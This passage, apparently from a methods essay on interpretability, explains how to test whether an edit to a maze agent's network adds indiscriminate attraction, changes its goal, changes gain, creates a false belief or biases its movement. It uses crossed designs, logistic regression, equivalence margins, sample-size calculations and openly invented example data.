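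A limited extra pull could explain much of the same pattern. Suppose the drive toward sugar exceeds the drive toward alcohol by 4 and the drive toward maltodextrin by 1. Under the choice rule used for the maze mouse, rats would choose alcohol over sugar 2 percent of the time and maltodextrin over sugar 27 percent. Adding 3 to the drive toward the paired drink raises these figures to 27 and 88 percent, so rats would now prefer maltodextrin to sugar but still prefer sugar to alcohol. Doubling the drive toward the paired drink could have the same effect. If the drives were 4 for sugar, 3 for maltodextrin and 1 for alcohol, doubling would raise maltodextrin to 6, above sugar, but alcohol only to 2.

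A choice between two attractive objects is therefore weak evidence of how an edit works. If an edit fails to draw an agent away from its favourite object, the researcher should repeat the test with a closer alternative before concluding that the edit depends on the agent's preferences.

Fraser and colleagues also contrast their results with those of Warlow and colleagues, whose rats gave up sugar for cocaine. The laser stayed on for eight seconds after each choice in the cocaine experiment but followed the rat's licking in the alcohol experiment. The rats also drank the alcohol but received the cocaine by injection. Either difference might explain why stimulation overcame the preference for sugar only in the cocaine study.

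### Learned value that outlasts its task

Past rewards can make a feature salient even when it no longer earns anything. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis showed this in people in 2011 and called it value-driven attentional capture. Participants first earned money by finding circles of particular colours. They then had to find the one shape that differed from the rest, when colour no longer mattered and there was no money to earn. They still responded more slowly when one of the other shapes had a previously rewarded colour.

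The participants still found the right shape, so an attraction score would miss such an effect because it counts only arrivals. Timing the agent would help detect it.

Leathers argues that learned salience of this kind explains the early reward signals in LIP. If so, the signals should disappear when the monkey can't easily tell a rewarded picture from an unrewarded one. To test this, Leathers offered monkeys a choice between a picture that always earned a small reward and one of two other pictures that looked almost identical to each other. One earned a large reward and the other earned nothing.

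The monkeys could partly tell the similar pictures apart. They nearly always chose the large-reward picture over the safe one, but chose the worthless picture only about half the time. Leathers compared trials in which they chose one or the other of the two similar pictures. As a group, 41 LIP neurons showed no significant difference between these trials in the first quarter of a second. The reward affected firing earlier and more strongly in the amygdala than in LIP.

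The result fits Leathers's explanation, but Leathers also raises the possibility that a monkey that chose the worthless picture may have mistaken it for the valuable one. LIP could then have been representing the value of what the monkey believed it saw. The experiment does not resolve this ambiguity between salience and false belief, which the maze edits share.

When a researcher changes an agent's task, value learned in the old task can also make gain look like an added pull. Suppose old training has left the agent with a drive of +1 toward cheese, although its task is now to find a bell. Without an edit, it goes to the cheese 73 percent of the time. An edit that doubles the drive raises that rate to 88 percent, a score of +0.15. An edit that adds a pull of 1 would give the same score.

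The researcher can separate these explanations by repeating the test with a neutral object that shares no colour or shape with the agent's old targets.

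## Scoring the three tests together

Each of the three tests rules out only some explanations of an edit. A researcher can rule out more by crossing the tests, so that every object appears in every arrangement and under every task, and then fitting one statistical model to all the results.

### The crossed design

Suppose an agent takes its task as an input and stands at a fork, with the edited location at the end of one branch. The design has four factors, each with two settings:

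- The edit is on or off.
- The edited location holds cheese or a neutral block.
- The other branch holds cheese or nothing.
- The task is to fetch cheese or to find a bell that is out of sight.

The last three factors combine to make eight scenes. The researcher runs each scene in many mazes, with and without the edit. An object swap changes the second factor. A relocation moves the cheese from the edited location to the other branch and puts a block in its place.

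Each run has a yes-or-no outcome, which is whether the agent reached the edited location. Logistic regression models the log-odds of such an outcome as a sum of terms:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b_s + u_m + E × (k₀ + k₁O + k₂L + k₃T + k₄OT)

Here p is the probability of reaching the edited location, b_s is the unedited log-odds in scene s, and u_m adjusts for how hard the location is to reach in each maze. E is 1 with the edit and 0 without it. O is +½ for cheese at the edited location and −½ for a block. L is +½ for cheese on the other branch and −½ for nothing, and T is +½ for fetching cheese and −½ for finding the bell.

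With this coding, k₀ is the average shift in log-odds that the edit causes. The other coefficients are interactions, meaning differences between shifts. For example, k₁ is how much more the edit shifts the agent toward cheese than toward a block. If cheese has a drive of +2 when the agent is fetching it and 0 when the agent is looking for the bell, the four models of an edit predict these values:

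| Term | Added attraction of 3 | Goal edit, cheese raised by 3 | Gain, doubled | Belief that overrides sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift (k₀) | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Object (k₁) | 0 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Other branch (k₂) | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Task (k₃) | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Object and task together (k₄) | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 |

Added attraction produces an average shift and no interactions. The goal edit interacts with the object and also makes cheese on the other branch draw the agent away. Both the goal edit and gain make the object term positive, so a researcher who ran only the cheese-fetching task could confuse them. If the false belief adds to what the agent sees instead of overriding it, the average shift is 1, the task term is +2 and the other terms are zero.

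The maze term u_m accounts for differences between mazes in the unedited drive toward the edited location. Suppose this drive is −3 in half the mazes and +3 in the other half, and the edit adds 3 everywhere. The overall arrival rate rises from 50 to 75 percent, a shift of only 1.09 in log-odds. Fitting a separate baseline for each maze recovers the edit's effect of 3. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses the same kind of term, called a random intercept, for medical cases that the researchers ran 20 times each.

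### Why "indiscriminate" needs its own test

Calling an edit indiscriminate means claiming that its effect does not differ between objects. An ordinary significance test can't establish this. Suppose the edited agent reaches cheese in 15 of 20 mazes and a block in 11 of another 20. The difference is not significant (p = 0.18), but the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 4 points in favour of the block to 44 points in favour of the cheese, so the experiment was too small to rule out a large difference.

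Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them made this mistake.

Equivalence testing assumes that a meaningful difference exists unless the data show otherwise. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain that the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The researcher then tests two hypotheses, that the true difference is above the margin and that it is below minus the margin. Rejecting both at the 5 percent level establishes equivalence. This gives the same result as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between minus the margin and the margin.

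Robot researchers already use this method. Many robot models generate a movement by refining random noise over several steps. In *When One Step Is Enough*, Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single step works as well. They used a margin of 3 percentage points and the same starting conditions for both versions. Of 36 comparisons in simulation, 23 showed equivalence, 6 showed a difference and 7 were inconclusive. In one inconclusive case the success rates were 71 and 70 percent, but the interval for the difference ran from −1 to +3 points, which reached the margin.

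Their trials on a real arm show that an average can hide opposite effects. Over four tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 79.0 percent of trials with several steps and 78.5 percent with one. But using one step raised its success at opening an oven from 63 to 73 percent and lowered its success at closing the oven from 87 to 74 percent. An edit could likewise favour cheese in one task and blocks in another, and its average object term would be zero. The term for object and task together would reveal this.

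Before seeing the results, the researcher should set the margin based on the size of effect that a rival explanation predicts. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare eight similar models, because a separate high-fidelity group differed from them by 30 to 48 points. The paper also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. While the agent is looking for the bell, a goal edit that raises the drive for cheese by 3 gives an attraction score of +0.45 for cheese and zero for a block. A margin of 0.10 (10 points) is less than a quarter of that gap.

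### How many mazes

For two success rates that are truly equal, Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* give the number of runs per group as

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × π(100 − π) / d²

where π is the success rate in percent and d is the margin in percentage points. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal curve. For a 5 percent error rate z₁ is 1.645. For 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence when it is true, z₂ is 1.282. With a success rate of 70 percent and a margin of 10 points:

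n = 2 × 8.56 × 70 × 30 / 100 ≈ 360

So the researcher needs about 360 independent mazes for each object. A 5-point margin would take four times as many, about 1,440. If the true difference were 3 points instead of zero, the 10-point margin would take about 530.

These figures are for comparing arrival rates with the edit on. An attraction score also subtracts the unedited rate, which adds uncertainty. If the unedited rates are near 50 percent and every condition uses different mazes, comparing two scores requires about 790 mazes per condition.

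Running both objects in the same mazes lowers the number. The precision then depends on how often the two outcomes disagree, for example because the agent reaches the cheese in a maze but not the block. Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, give the variance of the difference as

(share of pairs that disagree − difference²) / number of pairs

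When the true difference is zero, the number of mazes needed is 8.56 times the share of pairs that disagree, divided by the squared margin (0.01 for 10 points). At a success rate of 70 percent, 42 percent of pairs would disagree if the outcomes were unrelated. That gives 360 mazes again, although each maze now serves for both objects. If only 20 percent of pairs disagree, 172 mazes are enough, and if 10 percent do, 86 are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites similar gains for language models, where paired comparisons can be several times more powerful.

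For an agent without memory, such as the maze mouse, the researcher can calculate each arrival probability exactly, as described earlier. This removes the randomness of individual runs and leaves only the variation between mazes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) similarly recommends analysing a language model's next-token probabilities instead of sampled answers.

Testing on more mazes gives a more precise answer about one network, but a claim about every network trained the same way requires testing several, because each may respond differently to the edit. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, reanalysed a comparison of two training methods that used two networks per method. The methods' average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the chance of establishing equivalence within 0.01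 was about 3 percent. Raising that chance to 80 percent would have required twelve networks per method, even if the methods were equal.

### Two invented edits

The data below are invented. A researcher runs the same 1,000 mazes in all eight scenes, once without an edit, once with edit A and once with edit B. The last three columns show the number of runs in which the agent reached the edited location.

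| Task | Edited location | Other branch | No edit | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch cheese | Cheese | Nothing | 600 | 880 | 900 |
| Fetch cheese | Block | Nothing | 300 | 685 | 540 |
| Fetch cheese | Cheese | Cheese | 300 | 675 | 535 |
| Fetch cheese | Block | Cheese | 110 | 375 | 130 |
| Find the bell | Cheese | Nothing | 310 | 690 | 730 |
| Find the bell | Block | Nothing | 300 | 680 | 535 |
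| Find the bell | Cheese | Cheese | 305 | 690 | 545 |
| Find the bell | Block | Cheese | 295 | 670 | 340 |

If the mazes are all alike, the coefficients can be calculated by hand. In the first row, edit A raises the odds of arrival from 600/400 = 1.5 to 880/120 = 7.33. The odds ratio is 4.89, and the shift is its logarithm, 1.59. In the second row, the odds ratio is 5.07 and the shift is 1.62. The difference between the shifts, −0.04, is the logarithm of the ratio of odds ratios that Dow, Norton and Donahoe describe. The object term is the average of the four comparisons of cheese with a block, and the other terms are similar averages.

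The researcher chose a margin of ±0.5 in log-odds, which is about 10 percentage points when the success rate is near 70 percent. The 90 percent intervals in brackets are calculated as if all runs were independent, so pairing the runs would usually narrow the intervals.

| Term | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 1.60 (1.54 to 1.66) | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.06) |
| Object | 0.00 (−0.12 to 0.12) | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.92) |
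| Other branch | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.11) | −0.80 (−0.92 to −0.68) |
| Task | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.11) | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.12) |
| Object and task together | −0.04 (−0.28 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.26 to 0.23) |

Edit A adds the same attraction in every scene. All four interactions are within the margin, so the researcher can call the edit indiscriminate with respect to these objects and tasks. A false belief about cheese would have had no effect while the agent was looking for the bell. The only serious alternative explanation left is that the edit acts directly on the agent's movements.

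With 100 mazes instead of 1,000, the intervals would be about three times as wide. The object term would still lie within the margin, but the interval for the term for object and task together would run from −0.80 to +0.71. That term compares two differences, each from half the data, so it needs four times as many mazes as the object term for the same precision.

Edit B is mixed. It draws the agent to a block in both tasks when there is no cheese in the scene, so it adds some attraction to the place. The effect is 0.8 larger when there is cheese at the edited location and 0.8 smaller when there is cheese on the other branch. Gain at the edited location can't explain these changes, because its effect would depend on the task and would not change with what the other branch holds. The simplest explanation is that Edit B adds an attraction of 1.0 to the place and also acts as a goal edit, raising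 the drive for cheese by 0.8.

Edit B would look like a salience edit if we checked only that it attracts the agent to every object, and like a goal edit if we checked only that the object term was significant. The goal part also needs a test with a yellow block, because an edit that adds attraction to anything yellow would have given the same results.

### Ceilings and baselines

Edit B's extra pull toward cheese is much easier to see when the agent is looking for the bell than when it is fetching cheese. With nothing on the other branch, the attraction scores for cheese and the block differ by 18.5 points in the bell task (+0.42 for cheese and +0.235 for the block) but by only 6 points in the cheese task (+0.30 and +0.24). The agent already went to the cheese 60 percent of the time in the cheese task, so the cheese score had less room to rise.

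A stronger edit can hide a preference almost completely. Suppose an edit adds 4 to the drive toward everything and another 3 to the drive toward cheese. If both drives start at zero, the agent reaches the block 98.2 percent of the time and the cheese 99.9 percent. The rates differ by only 1.7 points, so they count as equivalent under a 10-point margin even though the edit favours cheese.

The sample size formula makes this worse because it requires fewer runs as the success rate approaches 100 percent. UC Davis Health's *Equivalence Test* gives an example with a success rate of 85 percent and a 10-point margin, which requires 219 patients per group. At 98 percent, the same formula requires 34. A researcher could therefore establish equivalence with the fewest runs by using an edit too strong to show any preference, which is another reason to choose a strength at which the agent's choices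 still vary.

Arguing about a ceiling after the experiment is less satisfactory. *Robustness of statistical methods* describes a dispute over an experiment in which thinking about cleanliness made people judge wrongdoing less harshly. A replication found no difference, and a critic objected that many participants had given the highest possible rating, which could have hidden a difference. Other researchers analysed the same ratings and disagreed.

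Differences in baseline can also create an apparent preference. When the agent is fetching cheese, edit A has an attraction score of +0.28 for cheese and +0.385 for the block. In percentage points, the edit appears to draw the agent more strongly to the block, and with 1,000 mazes the difference is statistically significant. In log-odds, the shifts are nearly equal, at 1.59 for cheese and 1.62 for the block.

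The two scales can lead to opposite conclusions. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* gives an invented example in which a mentoring programme reduces resignations from 4.5 to 1.1 percent among remote staff and from 46.0 to 32.1 percent among on-site staff. The reduction is larger for on-site staff in percentage points but larger for remote staff in log-odds. Grossmann's *The Problem with Interactions* (2025) takes three success rates, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, and calculates what the fourth would be if there were no interaction. It would be 0.5 if effects add in percentage points, 0.4 if they multiply and about 0.53 if they add in log-odds.

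Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, recommends the log-odds coefficient for questions about underlying causes and changes in probability for practical ones. Whether an edit adds the same pull toward every object is a question about causes, so it calls for log-odds, which equal the drives under the choice rule used throughout. How often an edited robot will enter a dangerous area is a practical question, so it is sensible to report changes in probability as well.

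Log-odds are not a perfect measure of drives either. If the agent has to choose correctly at two forks, its chance of arriving is the product of two probabilities. Adding a pull of 1 at each fork raises the log-odds of arrival by 1.24 for an object with a drive of zero and by 1.04 for one with a drive of 2. This small interaction comes only from the shape of the maze, and scoring the choice at a single fork avoids it.

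Some comparisons do not depend on the scale. If the agent reaches two objects equally often without the edit, and reaches one more often than the other with it, that object gained more on any scale. The bell task is useful for this comparison because the agent reaches cheese and blocks almost equally often without the edit. An edit that makes the agent approach cheese more and a hazard less also affects the two differently on any scale.

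### Edits that act on movement

Suppose edit A actually made the agent more likely to turn left, much as strengthening channel 121 would probably make the maze mouse go up. If the edited location was always on the left, the results in all eight scenes would look exactly like added attraction, and testing more mazes of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

The control is to change the route while keeping the place and the edit fixed. For example, the researcher could start the agent on the other side of the fork, so that the edited location is now on its right, or move a wall so that the way there begins with a different turn. If the unedited agent goes to the edited location 30 percent of the time by either route, a shift of 1.6 in log-odds gives these results:

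| Edit | Location on the left | Location on the right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Pull toward the place | 68% | 68% |
| Bias toward turning left | 68% | 8% |

Adding a factor R to the model separates a pull toward the place from a bias toward turning left. R is +½ when the location is on the left and −½ when it is on the right, and the route term is the interaction between the edit and R. A pull toward the place gives an average shift of 1.6 and a route term of zero, while a bias toward turning left gives an average shift of zero and a route term of 3.2. If an edit does both, the average shift measures the pull and half the route term measures the bias, as long as the researcher uses the two routes equally often.

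The routes should be about the same length, because the maze edits lost much of their effect with distance. Two routes may not be enough, because an edit that favoured moving up the screen would pass the test in the table if both routes began by going up and then turned left or right. It is safer to approach the edited location from every direction the maze allows.
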